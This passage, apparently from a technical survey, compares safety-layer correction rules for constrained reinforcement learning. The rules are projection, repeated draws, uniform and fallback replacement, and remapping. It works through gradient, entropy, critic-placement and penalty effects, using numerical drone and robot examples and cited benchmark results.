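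Some methods described as truncation don't need Z. *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for humanoid locomotion, passes its Gaussian actions through a function that limits them instead of rejecting draws, so it corrects the log-probability with a Jacobian determinant, as in remapping.

### The number of draws

Each draw succeeds with probability Z, so the expected number of draws is 1/Z. The table shows how that number grows as the drone's policy drifts out of the safe set with its standard deviation fixed at 0.5.

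| Policy mean | Z | Expected draws | Average executed braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.0015 | 650 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 0.00000035 | 2.8 million | 0.57 |

Even the correct gradient can cause this drift. If the best action is to brake at 0.48, on the edge of the safe set, moving the mean further out improves the return because it concentrates the executed actions near the edge. Shrinking the standard deviation around a mean of 0.48 would have the same effect with about two draws per step, but that solution earns no higher return.

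A drone that has to act every tenth of a second can't wait for millions of draws, so the layer needs a limit. If it switches to the fallback controller after M unsafe draws, the density at a safe action is

[1 − (1 − Z)^M] · π(u) / Z

and the fallback action has an additional probability of (1 − Z)^M. Setting M = 1 gives fallback replacement, and the limit of large M gives the truncated density. With M = 100 and a mean of −1, the drone uses the fallback on 86 percent of steps. The truncated gradient is then biased, because it ignores the effect of the weights on how often this happens.

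For convex sets, Stolz and colleagues switch to a random walk called hit-and-run after 100 failed draws. Each step starts from a safe point, picks a random line through it, finds where the line leaves the safe set, and draws the next point from the policy's density along the segment inside the set. After enough steps, the point approximately follows the truncated density, however small Z is. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of action components. The 2024 method used the walk for every action and ran about 170 times slower than PPO alone on a robot with six joints. Combining the two methods, with ordinary draws first, removed the longest delays of pure rejection sampling and was faster overall than either method alone.

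### Keeping Z high

The simplest way to raise Z is to penalize the learner for unsafe draws. Hung and colleagues do this by training on an augmented decision process. When a proposed action is unsafe, the process leaves the state unchanged, gives no task reward and applies a penalty K, and then the layer draws again. This pause exists only in the training data, since the real drone does not wait.

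This also removes the need for log Z, because an unsafe draw in the augmented process is an action with its own consequence. The ordinary density π therefore describes the agent's behaviour, and the standard SAC update applies.

Hung and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original problem is still optimal in the augmented one. If a policy always proposes an unsafe action in some state, it stays there forever and its discounted return is −K/(1 − γ). A safe action is better because it earns at least zero now and, at worst, leads to the same penalties starting one step later. The proof requires rewards that are never negative, so they rescale rewards to between 0 and 1. If the drone instead received −1 for each step of flight and only −0.1 for each unsafe proposal, the policy could do better by never proposing a safe action.

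The relative weight of penalty and reward is hard to choose, so one policy is trained for all weights, with the weight given as an input. In two robot tasks, policies trained with a single fixed weight did not achieve both a high return and a high share of safe proposals. The size of K made little difference.

The table compares their method with a version of SAC that uses projection and a correction penalty. The times are for one million actions after training.

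| Task | Safe proposals, Hung and colleagues | Safe proposals, projection | Time, Hung and colleagues | Time, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 98% | 93% | 45 s | 303 s |
| HalfCheetah | 78% | 78% | 57 s | 254 s |
| Hopper | 99% | 40% | 62 s | 175 s |
| Hopper at a set speed | 80% | 60% | 64 s | 97 s |

Across all eight tasks, 72 to 100 percent of proposals were safe, so one or two draws would usually be enough. The times don't measure repeated draws, because Hung and colleagues projected the remaining unsafe proposals in testing. Fewer unsafe proposals also can't explain the whole difference in speed, since the two methods had the same share of safe proposals in HalfCheetah.

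They also compared their method with FOCOPS, which limits the long-run total of violations, after adding a projection to FOCOPS to enforce the constraints at every step. Their method earned more reward in all eight tasks, for example 5,000 against 3,060 with a four-legged robot and 13,200 against 6,800 with network traffic.

A wider policy can help when its mean is unsafe. In the braking example with a mean of −1, doubling the standard deviation to 1 cuts the expected number of draws from 650 to 15. Hung and colleagues tried a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian and saw a slight improvement, mostly early in training. For agents that learn Q-values instead of a policy, *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) adds a training term that keeps the values of forbidden actions below those of valid ones. With this term, the agents proposed fewer forbidden actions.

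### Checks and complete sets

Repeated draws and fallback replacement need only a yes-or-no check of whether an action is safe. The gradient correction also needs only this check, because the layer can estimate ∇θ log Z from the safe draws. The closed form for a box and the hit-and-run walk require knowing the shape of the safe set. Fallback replacement is the only one of the three procedures whose computing time does not depend on the size of the safe set.

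Uniform replacement normally requires knowing the whole safe set. If the layer can only check whether a given action is safe, it can draw uniformly from the full action range until an action passes. The expected number of draws is the volume of the full range divided by the volume of the safe set, regardless of what the policy proposes. That is 2.6 draws in the braking example and about 12 if the safe set fills 8 percent of the range, as in the Walker2D task.

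Krasowski and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which the layer checks several random actions near an unsafe proposal, executes the closest safe one, and uses the fallback if none is safe. This approximates projection without needing a description of the safe set.

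## Exploration and jumps at the edge of the safe set

With the same policy, projection, remapping and resampling can lead the agent to try very different actions. Suppose the action is a single number between −1 and 1, and the safe actions run from −1 to 0.2. In the current state, the policy draws its proposals from a Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. The edge of the safe set is one standard deviation below the mean, so 84 percent of the proposals are unsafe.

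### Which actions the agent tries

Projection changes that 84 percent of proposals to exactly 0.2. Repeated draws keep only the safe lower tail of the Gaussian, which takes about 6.3 draws per step. Uniform replacement swaps the 84 percent for actions drawn uniformly from the safe interval. Linear remapping executes 0.6a − 0.4 for every proposal a, which shifts and narrows the whole Gaussian. The last column gives the share of executed actions within 0.1 of −0.4, the middle of the safe interval.

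| Rule | Mean executed action | Standard deviation | Share near −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.183 | 0.052 | 0.02% |
| Repeated draws | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.14% |
| Uniform replacement | −0.321 | 0.367 | 14% |
| Linear remapping | −0.160 | 0.120 | 12% |

If the best action were −0.4, an agent with projection would try an action close to it about once in 4,400 steps, compared with about once in eight steps for an agent with linear remapping.

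Krasowski and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. Projection makes the agent explore the boundary far more than the interior, and a fallback controller makes it explore the fallback action far more than other actions. They also argue that remapping leaves the exploration strategy unaffected. In this example, remapping does preserve the shape of the distribution, but the executed actions vary only 60 percent as much as the proposed ones. An engineer who wants the original amount of exploration has to make the policy noisier.

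Once the policy stays clear of the edge, projection, repeated draws and uniform replacement agree on nearly every step because few proposals are unsafe. With a mean of −0.4, only about 0.1 percent are. Linear remapping still moves that mean to −0.64.

### The return as a function of the proposal

In the first example, the return equals the executed action, so the best safe action is 0.2. A graph of this example would show the proposal on the horizontal axis and the expected return on the vertical axis.

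With projection, the graph rises with a slope of 1 until the proposal reaches 0.2, then stays flat. With uniform replacement, it rises the same way but drops at the edge from 0.2 to −0.4, the average of the safe interval. Repeated draws produce a smaller drop, to 0.095, and its size changes with the policy. With linear remapping, the graph is a straight line with a slope of 0.6 over the whole range.

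A Gaussian policy improves by following the gradient of the average return over its proposals. Raising the mean slightly increases the return of proposals that stay safe, but pushes a few over the edge. The number that cross is proportional to the density of proposals at the edge, which is 1.21. With uniform replacement, the gradient is 0.16 × 1 from the safe proposals minus 0.6 × 1.21 from the drop in return at the edge, or −0.57. The table gives the gradient for each rule under this return and under a second one, −(u + 0.4)², where u is the executed action.

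| Rule | Gradient if the return is u | Gradient if the return is −(u + 0.4)² |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Repeated draws | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Uniform replacement | −0.57 | 0.13 |
| Linear remapping | 0.60 | −0.29 |

In the first case, uniform replacement drives the policy away from the edge. If the standard deviation stays at 0.2, the mean settles near 0.02, where 19 percent of proposals are still unsafe. The policy gives up some return to avoid the drop, and its mean can move closer to the edge at 0.2 only if the policy becomes less random.

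The second return is highest at −0.4, so the policy should lower its mean. Under uniform replacement, however, an unsafe proposal earns more on average than one at the edge, because a random safe action earns −0.12 on average and the boundary action earns −0.36. If the mean starts above about 0.17, the gradient therefore pushes it further into the unsafe range. The safety layer ends up choosing the actions, and the policy earns −0.12, although a policy centred on −0.4 with the same noise would earn −0.04.

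This can happen whenever the average return over the safe set is higher than the return at the edge. With a fallback controller, it depends on the return of the single fallback action. A fallback of −1 would earn −0.36 here, the same as the boundary, so the graph would have no jump. A fallback of −0.4 would give every unsafe proposal the highest possible return, so the policy would have no reason to learn that action itself.

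A deterministic policy has no noise to smooth the jump. Suppose such a policy climbs toward 0.2 in the first case, with uniform replacement as the correction rule. The slope is 1 until a training step moves the proposal past the edge, where the average return falls to −0.4 and the slope becomes zero. Walter and colleagues, whose algorithm differentiates through the safety layer, therefore require the layer to have at least a generalised derivative everywhere, which rules out jumps.

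Projection meets that requirement, but its plateau can still stop a deterministic policy from improving. Markgraf and colleagues also ran their single-state test in a quadrotor balancing task, with a critic that takes proposed actions as input. The policy got stuck at an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe action. They attribute this to a flat-lining critic and note that an inaccurate critic may reduce the problem. For example, a network that rounds off the corner at the edge of the safe set leaves some slope on the plateau.

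Walter and colleagues also propose a compromise between remapping and projection, the hyperbolic ray mask. Let c be the centre of the safe set and λ the distance from c to the proposal. The distances λ_safe and λ_all are the same as in the ordinary ray mask. The executed action lies at a distance from c of

λ_safe · tanh(λ / λ_safe) / tanh(λ_all / λ_safe)

The second tanh ensures that the most extreme proposal reaches the edge, whereas radial squashing never reaches it. In the example, the mask maps 0.4 to 0.13 and 0 to −0.04, while linear remapping maps them to −0.16 and −0.4. The mask's slope at 0.4 is 0.25, so the policy still gets a gradient there, but a weaker one than with linear remapping.

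### Continuity in the action and in the state

A correction rule is continuous in the action if a small change in the proposed action causes only a small change in the executed action. Projection onto a convex set meets a stronger condition, because it never moves two proposals further apart. It still has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. In the example, the slope changes from 1 to 0 at the edge of the safe set. With several action components, it also changes where the nearest point moves from a flat side to a corner.

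Continuity in the state concerns how the executed action changes when the proposal stays the same but the safe set changes as the drone moves. Suppose the policy keeps proposing 0.4 and the upper limit of the safe interval falls from 0.41 to 0.39. Projection changes the executed action from 0.40 to 0.39, and linear remapping changes it from −0.013 to −0.027. A fallback controller that always executes −1 changes it from 0.40 to −1. Uniform replacement can change it to any value in the safe interval.

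Such jumps can cause chattering and can also affect the safety proof. The barrier theorem that Yang and colleagues use applies only to controllers that are Lipschitz continuous in the state, so it doesn't cover a rule that jumps. A layer that checks the possible next states against a control-invariant set at every step doesn't need the theorem, so it can jump and remain safe.

Remapping is continuous in the state only if its centre moves smoothly, and the Chebyshev centre, which Yang and colleagues use, may not. If the safe set is a long rectangle, the largest ball that fits inside it can sit at many places along its length, and the solver may return distant centres for two neighbouring states. The executed action then jumps even though the safe set has hardly changed. A rule for choosing among the possible centres, such as taking the one nearest the middle of the set, would prevent this.

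A Gaussian policy makes part of the difference between the rules harder to see. As the limit moves across the range of proposed actions, the share of unsafe proposals grows gradually, so the distribution of executed actions changes smoothly even with uniform replacement, although the individual motor commands still jump.

### When the safe set is not convex

*Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a drone with an obstacle in front of it. The drone can pass on either side, so its safe actions form two separate intervals. Earlier methods for continuous actions had been applied only to convex sets, according to the paper.

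Suppose the only safe actions are those from −1 to −0.2, which pass on the left, and those from 0.2 to 1, which pass on the right. Projection turns a proposal of −0.01 into −0.2 and a proposal of 0.01 into 0.2. The executed action jumps by 0.4 at zero but is constant between zero and each safe interval, so a deterministic policy that proposes −0.1 gets no gradient, even if passing on the right would earn much more reward.

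Remapping cannot remove the jump, because any continuous map that reaches both intervals, invertible or not, also sends some proposals into the gap between them. But an engineer who accepts a jump can still avoid the plateaus:

u = 0.8a − 0.2 if a < 0, and u = 0.8a + 0.2 if a ≥ 0

This map never sends two proposals to the same action, and its slope is 0.8 everywhere except at the jump. It reaches every safe action except −0.2, though it gets arbitrarily close to that one. So in this example the obstacle makes the jump unavoidable, but projection causes the aliasing.

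A set that is all in one piece can also be non-convex. If both components of an action run from −1 to 1 and only the actions where both are positive are unsafe, the safe set is L-shaped. Projection moves the proposal (0.50, 0.51) to (0, 0.51) and the proposal (0.51, 0.50) to (0.51, 0), so two neighbouring proposals end up about 0.72 apart. A ray mask centred at (−0.5, −0.5) moves both to points near the inner corner. The mask still works because the set has no gaps along any ray from this centre. Walter and colleagues call such sets star-shaped.

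Repeated draws need no change. For a union of separate convex sets, Stolz and colleagues suggest a faster method, which picks a set with probability proportional to the policy's mass inside it and then draws from the policy's density truncated to that set. If the drone's policy has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, the drone passes on the right with probability 0.82. Hit-and-run does not apply to other non-convex sets, so they recommend a fallback action after a limited number of draws. Their training experiments did not test unions of intervals.

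The agent can also choose between the pieces explicitly. In their 2024 work on masks, Stolz and colleagues propose investigating hybrid algorithms, which combine discrete and continuous actions. The drone could then choose a side with a discrete action and its exact movement with a continuous one. In Richter and colleagues' table-tennis robot, by contrast, the optimisation layer enforces limits on each joint's motion, which form a convex set, while the policy learns the non-convex parts of the task, such as avoiding obstacles. Their mapping guarantee therefore covers the joint limits but not the obstacles.

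The simplest solution is to keep only one convex part of the safe set. This makes projection continuous again, but the best action may be in the discarded part.

### Data for the critic and for on-policy methods

The correction rule determines which executed actions appear in the training data. With projection in the original example, 84 percent of the executed actions in this state are 0.2, and the rest are lower. A critic trained on executed actions can learn the value of the action 0.2 accurately and still have a poor estimate of the slope there, which a deterministic policy needs.

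For a rough comparison, suppose the critic is a straight line fitted to equally noisy returns. The number of samples needed to estimate its slope to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the variance of the executed actions, so projection needs about five times as many samples as linear remapping and almost 50 times as many as uniform replacement. With a neural critic, which is not a straight line, uniform replacement has a smaller advantage if the return is strongly curved, because much of its data comes from actions far from those the policy would choose.

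If the critic takes proposed actions as input instead, uniform replacement gives the same unsafe proposal a different executed action each time. When the return equals the executed action, the returns for a single unsafe proposal have a standard deviation of 0.35. The critic also has to fit a sudden drop in expected return at the edge of the safe set, which a smooth network approximates with a steep slope.

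A poor spread of actions is a bigger problem for on-policy methods because they discard their data after each update. In a batch of 2,000 steps from states like this one, projection would execute the same action about 1,680 times. An off-policy method could still learn from older data, collected when the policy proposed other actions.

On-policy methods also need actions sampled from the current policy, and corrected actions do not meet this requirement. For the example's Gaussian policy, the derivative of log π(u) with respect to the mean is (u − 0.4)/0.04. Its average over the policy's own proposals is zero, so adding a constant to every advantage does not change the average update. Its average over the actions executed after projection is −5.4. If a learner mistakenly treated these actions as its own proposals, advantages that were too high by 0.1 everywhere would add −0.54 to the gradient,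 which is more than three times the size of the correct gradient, 0.16, and in the opposite direction.

### The entropy of proposals and of executed actions

If SAC computes its entropy bonus from the proposals, the bonus doesn't reflect how the safety layer changes their randomness. The Gaussian in the example has an entropy of −0.19 (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative). The entropy of the executed actions is 0.14 with uniform replacement, −0.70 with linear remapping and −1.27 with repeated draws. With projection it is minus infinity, because a single action has positive probability.

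With projection, this mismatch rewards unsafe proposals when the best action is on the edge of the safe set. Suppose again that the return equals the executed action. A policy that stays inside the safe set needs a small standard deviation to execute actions consistently close to 0.2. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.01 would lower the policy's entropy by log 20, or about 3.0. A policy with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 executes exactly 0.2 on 99.9 percent of steps and keeps the full entropy bonus. SAC's objective is therefore higher for the second policy, even though its executed actions are almost deterministic.

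With uniform replacement, the entropy bonus can be too small. A policy that proposes 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of −3.2, but its executed actions are spread evenly over the safe set, which is as random as they can be. SAC would push the policy to widen its proposals, which would not change its behaviour at first.

For repeated draws, Stolz and colleagues use an exact formula for the entropy of a truncated Gaussian with one component:

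H = ½ log(2πeσ²) + log Z − [βf(β) − αf(α)] / (2Z)

Here α and β are the lower and upper limits of the safe interval, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and f is the standard normal density. The three terms in the example are −0.19, −1.84 and +0.76, which add up to −1.27. If the safe set is a box and the components are independent, their entropies add.

If the safe set consists of several intervals, the entropy also includes the uncertainty about which interval the action comes from:

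H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + Σ wᵢHᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the probability of interval i, and Hᵢ is the entropy within it. Stolz and colleagues omit the weights from the second sum in their printed formula, apparently by mistake. A uniform distribution over the drone's two intervals, each 0.8 long, has an entropy of log 1.6, or 0.47. The weighted formula gives this value, while the printed one gives 0.25.

The table compares the rules on these properties. The continuity columns assume a convex safe set that changes smoothly with the state. The last column refers to the original example, where the proposals have an entropy of −0.19.

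| Rule | Continuous in the action | Continuous in the state | With two separate safe intervals | Entropy of executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Yes, with kinks | Yes | Jumps in the gap, with a plateau on each side | −∞ |
| Repeated draws | No | No | Work unchanged | −1.27 |
| Uniform replacement | No | No | Works unchanged | 0.14 |
| Fallback replacement | No | No | Works unchanged | −∞ |
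| Linear remapping | Yes | Yes, if the centre moves smoothly | Needs a jump but no plateau | −0.70 |

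## Deciding what the learner is told about corrections

After choosing a correction rule, an engineer still has to decide how much information about the corrections to give the learning algorithm. The engineer can treat the safety layer as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The training data can contain proposed actions, executed actions or both, and the engineer can choose whether to penalize corrections. These choices don't affect the drone's safety, but they change the gradients used to update the policy.

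### Placing the layer in the environment or in the policy

If the layer is part of the environment, the agent's action is the one it proposed, and the correction is part of how the environment responds. The learning algorithm therefore needs no changes. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this reasoning to justify the already common practice of clipping a robot's commands to the range its motors can handle.

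If the layer is part of the policy, the agent's action is the corrected one that gets executed. The correction is then the last step of the policy's computation, so training a deterministic policy requires differentiating through it. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) takes this approach so that the constraints affect the network's gradient.

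| | Layer in the environment | Layer in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action given to the critic | Proposed | Executed |
| Next action in the critic's target | The next proposal | The next proposal after correction |
| Slope for a deterministic policy | Taken at the proposal | Taken at the executed action, times the projection's Jacobian |

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value function, the best achievable return from each state, is the same for both placements. In both cases a state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a new state. The placements differ only in whether the correction is treated as part of the step before it or the step after it, so a given policy network earns the same return either way.

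Neither placement has a good policy that the other lacks, because the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it.

The theorem compares two ways of training with the same layer, so it doesn't require the largest control-invariant set. Oh and colleagues need that set because they compare a layer with the best safe policy. But the theorem describes only the optimum, and training can approach it along different paths under the two placements.

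### When the placement makes no difference

For some algorithms even the paths are the same. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, and its critic estimates only V(s), the value of a state. It computes the advantage from recorded rewards and these values:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on recorded rewards instead of the critic. Neither formula contains an action. The other factor in the gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), uses the proposed action in both placements, because Gros and colleagues proved that this gives an unbiased gradient for a projected policy. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that training runs with the same starting weights receive identical updates throughout. In their pendulum experiments, A2C's average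 return was −177.09 with either placement, and the standard deviation was 31.28.

The proof covers only algorithms that follow the policy gradient theorem directly, so it does not apply to PPO or SAC. It also assumes that the policy placement uses the gradient proposed by Gros and colleagues, which does not take into account a useful fact about the layer.

*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) covers the case where the layer clips actions to an interval. All proposals beyond the same limit have the same result, so the differences between their log-probability derivatives only add noise to the gradient estimate. The method replaces each of these derivatives with the derivative of the log of the total probability beyond the limit. This lowers the estimate's variance and keeps it unbiased.

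Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and proposals above 0.2 are unsafe. For the unsafe proposals, the derivative of the log probability density with respect to the mean averages 1.44, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The method uses the average, 1.44, for every unsafe proposal. In simulated robot tasks, it generally did better than the standard policy gradient, which uses each proposal's own derivative.

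The limits can depend on the state, so the method suits a safety layer whose safe set is a box, as long as the policy draws each action component independently. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the idea to other transformations of the action and gives a stronger guarantee on the variance.

### The flat critic

For a deterministic policy, the two placements have different formulas. When the layer is in the environment, the critic's true value for a proposal is the value of the action it leads to:

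Q_env(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a))

All proposals that lead to the same executed action therefore have the same value. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. In the half-plane example, the best action is (0.2, 1), and actions are safe if u₁ is at most 1. The value of an unsafe proposal (a₁, a₂) is −0.64 − (a₂ − 1)². It doesn't depend on a₁, so the slope at (2, 0.5) is (0, 1.0).

The policy placement gave the same slope earlier, after the Jacobian had deleted the first component. By the chain rule, this is true in general:

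∇a Q_env(s, a) = M · ∇u Q(s, u), with the right-hand slope taken at u = φ(s, a)

With exact critics, both placements produce the same gradient, and learning gets stuck in the same places. Any difference between them must come from errors in the learned critics.

These errors can help when the layer is in the environment, since a neural critic tends to smooth the corner in the value function at the edge of the safe set. As a crude model, suppose the critic outputs the true value averaged over all first components within 0.5 of the proposed one. At a₁ = 1.2, part of this window lies inside the safe set, so the critic's slope is −0.39 instead of zero, and the policy moves back toward the safe set. At a₁ = 2, the whole window lies on the plateau, so the slope is still zero.

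The policy placement doesn't benefit in this way. Its critic may also be wrong, but the Jacobian multiplies the first component of the slope by zero, whatever its value. Rounding isn't always enough, however, since the policy in the single-state quadrotor test got stuck.

Markgraf and colleagues' full experiments used four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a flat quadrotor, steering a point mass around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They tested A2C and TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. They did seven training runs for each setting and evaluated them on ten random seeds. The table shows results for TD3 without any penalty, and gives the policy placement's computing time relative to the environment placement's.

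| Task | Return, layer in environment | Return, layer in policy | Corrections per episode, environment / policy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 0.01 / 4.1 | 6.0× |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | 194 / 200 | 12.0× |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | 84 / 82 | 3.6× |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | 17 / 23 | 12.3× |

The environment placement did clearly better in every task except the pendulum, which fits the idea that a rounded critic helps. But results varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of 20 and 23 in navigation, and some of the policy-placement runs never converged.

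The extra computing time grows with the difficulty of the projection problem. In navigation, the solver only has to place one action inside a known safe set. In the other tasks, it has to ensure that every possible next state lies inside a safe set.

### Four kinds of training record

An actor-critic algorithm usually learns from records that contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The reward and the next state come from the action the machine executed, but the engineer can choose which action to store with them. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record, where r is the reward for the executed action and h is a penalty for the correction.

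| Record | Action stored | Reward stored | Suitable learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | a | r | On-policy and off-policy |
| Proposed action with penalty | a | r − h | On-policy and off-policy |
| Executed action | φ(s, a) | r | Off-policy |
| Both | After a correction, one record of a and one of φ(s, a) | r − h for the first, r for the second | Off-policy |

On-policy learners need actions from their current policy, so they have to store the action the policy proposed, as *Safety Filtering While Training* also recommends. An off-policy learner can treat the safety layer as an expert and learn from the action the layer chose.

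With projection, an executed-action record is also accurate under the environment placement, because if the agent had proposed φ(s, a), the layer would have left it unchanged, with the same result. However, a critic that learns only from these records has no data for unsafe proposals.

Storing both the proposed and executed actions fills this gap. Suppose that the half-plane policy proposes (2, 0.5), the layer executes (1, 0.5), and the penalty is the squared distance between them. The proposal is then recorded with a value of −1.89 and the executed action with −0.89. A critic that fits both records has values that rise from the proposal back toward the safe set. Without the penalty, both records would have the value −0.89, and the critic would correctly learn no slope between them.

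This reasoning fails for remapping, because remapping also changes safe proposals. In the braking example, linear remapping turns the proposal −1 into 0.86. Recording 0.86 as the action would teach the learner that proposing 0.86 brakes at 0.86, when that proposal actually brakes at about 1.57. Krasowski and colleagues therefore warn against recording the executed action when using continuous remapping.

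An agent that learns a model of the machine as well as a policy needs a different record of its actions for each. Eisele and colleagues store the executed actions for learning the model, since those actions moved the machine. They store the proposed actions for training the policy, because their reward includes a penalty that depends on the proposal.

### Matching the critic to the policy update

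Advice conflicts on which actions the critic should learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends executed actions, since the critic would otherwise assign outcomes to actions that never happened. This is right if the safety layer is part of the policy. If the layer is part of the environment, the critic should learn from proposed actions, because the outcome is the real consequence of proposing them.

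Engineers have to avoid the mixture that Lin and colleagues tested with DDPG, in which the critic learns from executed actions but the policy uses the critic's slope at the proposed action. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* compares a TD3 version of this mixture with one that uses proposed actions throughout. The table gives average returns over ten runs, with and without a penalty for violating the constraint.

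| Robot and constraint | Mixed | Mixed, with penalty | Proposed throughout | Proposed throughout, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, total squared torque | −4.65 | 9.90 | 17.81 | 19.70 |
| HalfCheetah, total power | 6,062 | 6,759 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Hopper, power and angle-weighted torque | 987 | 2,245 | 3,179 | 3,261 |
| Walker2d, positive power only | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,460 | 4,898 |
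| Walker2d, power and angle-weighted torque | 856 | 931 | 3,959 | 4,102 |

The penalty helps the mixed version by keeping proposals close to the actions its critic was trained on, but a large gap remains in most of these tasks. The two versions did about equally well under several other limits on Reacher's power.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* describes a consistent way to train an executed-action critic for SAC. The algorithm stores both the proposed and the executed action. To compute the critic's target, it draws a proposal for the next state, passes it through the filter, and evaluates the critic on the result. The entropy bonus still uses the probability of the proposal. The policy's loss has a separate penalty for unsafe proposals, so the critic never needs to evaluate them.

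### What a correction penalty does

The most common penalty is the squared distance between the two actions:

h = w ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

The weight w sets the penalty's size relative to the task reward. In the half-plane example, the penalty's pull toward the safe set has strength 2w(a₁ − 1), which weakens as the proposal approaches the edge. Eisele and colleagues use the plain distance with a weight of 1, so the pull stays at 1 up to the edge and an update of ordinary size carries the proposal across. A fixed penalty for every correction is flat outside the safe set. It can guide a stochastic policy that samples some safe actions, but it gives a deterministic policy no direction unless the critic smooths the jump at the edge.

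With remapping, a penalty on distance would also charge the agent for safe proposals, so it makes little sense there.

*Safety Filtering While Training* gives a reason why a penalty should not reduce the best achievable return. If the layer corrects an action, the policy could have proposed the corrected action instead. The drone would do the same thing and the agent would avoid the penalty, so an optimal policy never incurs it.

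The argument assumes that the policy can control its proposals exactly, but a policy that explores with random noise can't. Suppose that actions are safe up to 0.2, the return equals the executed action, and the policy is a Gaussian whose standard deviation stays at 0.2. With projection and no penalty, the policy's mean keeps increasing, and the average executed action approaches the best value, 0.2. With a squared penalty of weight 1, the mean settles at 0.31, the layer corrects 71 percent of proposals, and the average executed action is 0.16. With a weight of 10, the mean settles at 0.09 and the layer corrects only 29 percent of proposals, but the average executed action falls to 0.05. The policy could recover this loss by becoming less random, but it would then explore less.

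*Safety Filtering While Training* tested four weights with PPO on a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor that had to fly a figure eight. The safety layer was active during training and evaluation, and the highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return | Rate of change of the commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 |

The standard deviation of the return was about 14 for every weight, so the returns for the first three weights are hard to tell apart. The penalty had a much clearer effect on smoothness.

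A penalty also changes the variance reduction of Fujita and Maeda, because proposals beyond the limit no longer all earn the same reward. They show that one can split the return, keeping the ordinary derivative for the immediate reward, which includes the penalty, and still using the less noisy derivative for future rewards.

### Reward penalty, per-sample loss and penalty critic

When the safety layer is part of the environment, the engineer subtracts the penalty h from the reward, and the critic learns the penalty together with the task. This doesn't work when the layer is part of the policy, because the critic receives only executed actions and the layer's Jacobian removes the gradient that the policy needs. The engineer then has to apply the penalty to the policy in another way.

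One option is a per-sample loss, which adds h for each recorded state directly to the policy's training loss. Markgraf and colleagues object that this covers only the current step, whereas a penalty in the reward also accounts for later corrections. They propose a second critic that takes the proposed action and estimates the discounted total of future penalties:

Q_pen(s, a) = E[ h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + … ]

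∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · M · ∇u Q(s, u) ] − E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇a Q_pen(s, a) ]

The slope of the penalty critic, Q_pen, bypasses the Jacobian. In a single-state illustration, the per-sample loss moved the policy to the edge of the safe set, while the penalty critic moved it into the interior, where the best action was.

An exact calculation doesn't reproduce this difference. Suppose the half-plane problem lasts one step and w is 1. The penalty critic then equals h, so it has the same slope as the per-sample loss. Both pull a₁ toward 1 with strength 2(a₁ − 1). With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and the proposal never crosses the edge. It ends at (1, 1) with a return of −0.64. An exact critic with a reward penalty gives the same result.

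Later penalties don't change this. They depend on the proposal only through the executed action, which stays the same when a₁ moves outside the safe set. An exact penalty critic for a longer problem can therefore move the policy along the edge of the safe set, but not out of the set.

The difference probably comes from the learned critic's errors. The squared penalty is zero inside the safe set and curves upward outside it. A network that blurs this transition has some slope at the edge, which is enough to push the proposal inside, where the full slope of the task critic takes over. The algorithm computes the per-sample loss directly from the projection, so the transition stays sharp. The table shows the slope in a₁ that the policy receives, using the same averaging window as before, 0.5 to either side, with w = 1. A negative number means a move toward the safe set.

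| Method | At a₁ = 2 | Just outside the edge, exact critics | Just outside the edge, blurred critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, no penalty | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Environment, reward penalty | −2 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Policy, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy, per-sample loss | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −2 | 0 | −0.25 |

A proposal could also cross the edge because of a large update step, or because updates from other states changed the shared weights. Either would help the per-sample loss as well.

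The blur does harm when the task rewards actions outside the safe set. If the best action were at u₁ = 3, the best safe action would lie on the edge of the set, where the blurred task critic would push outward with a strength of 2.25. With a reward penalty of weight 1, the proposal would settle at 1.33, and the layer would correct it every time. The per-sample loss would instead bring the proposal to the edge.

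### Penalties in the four tasks

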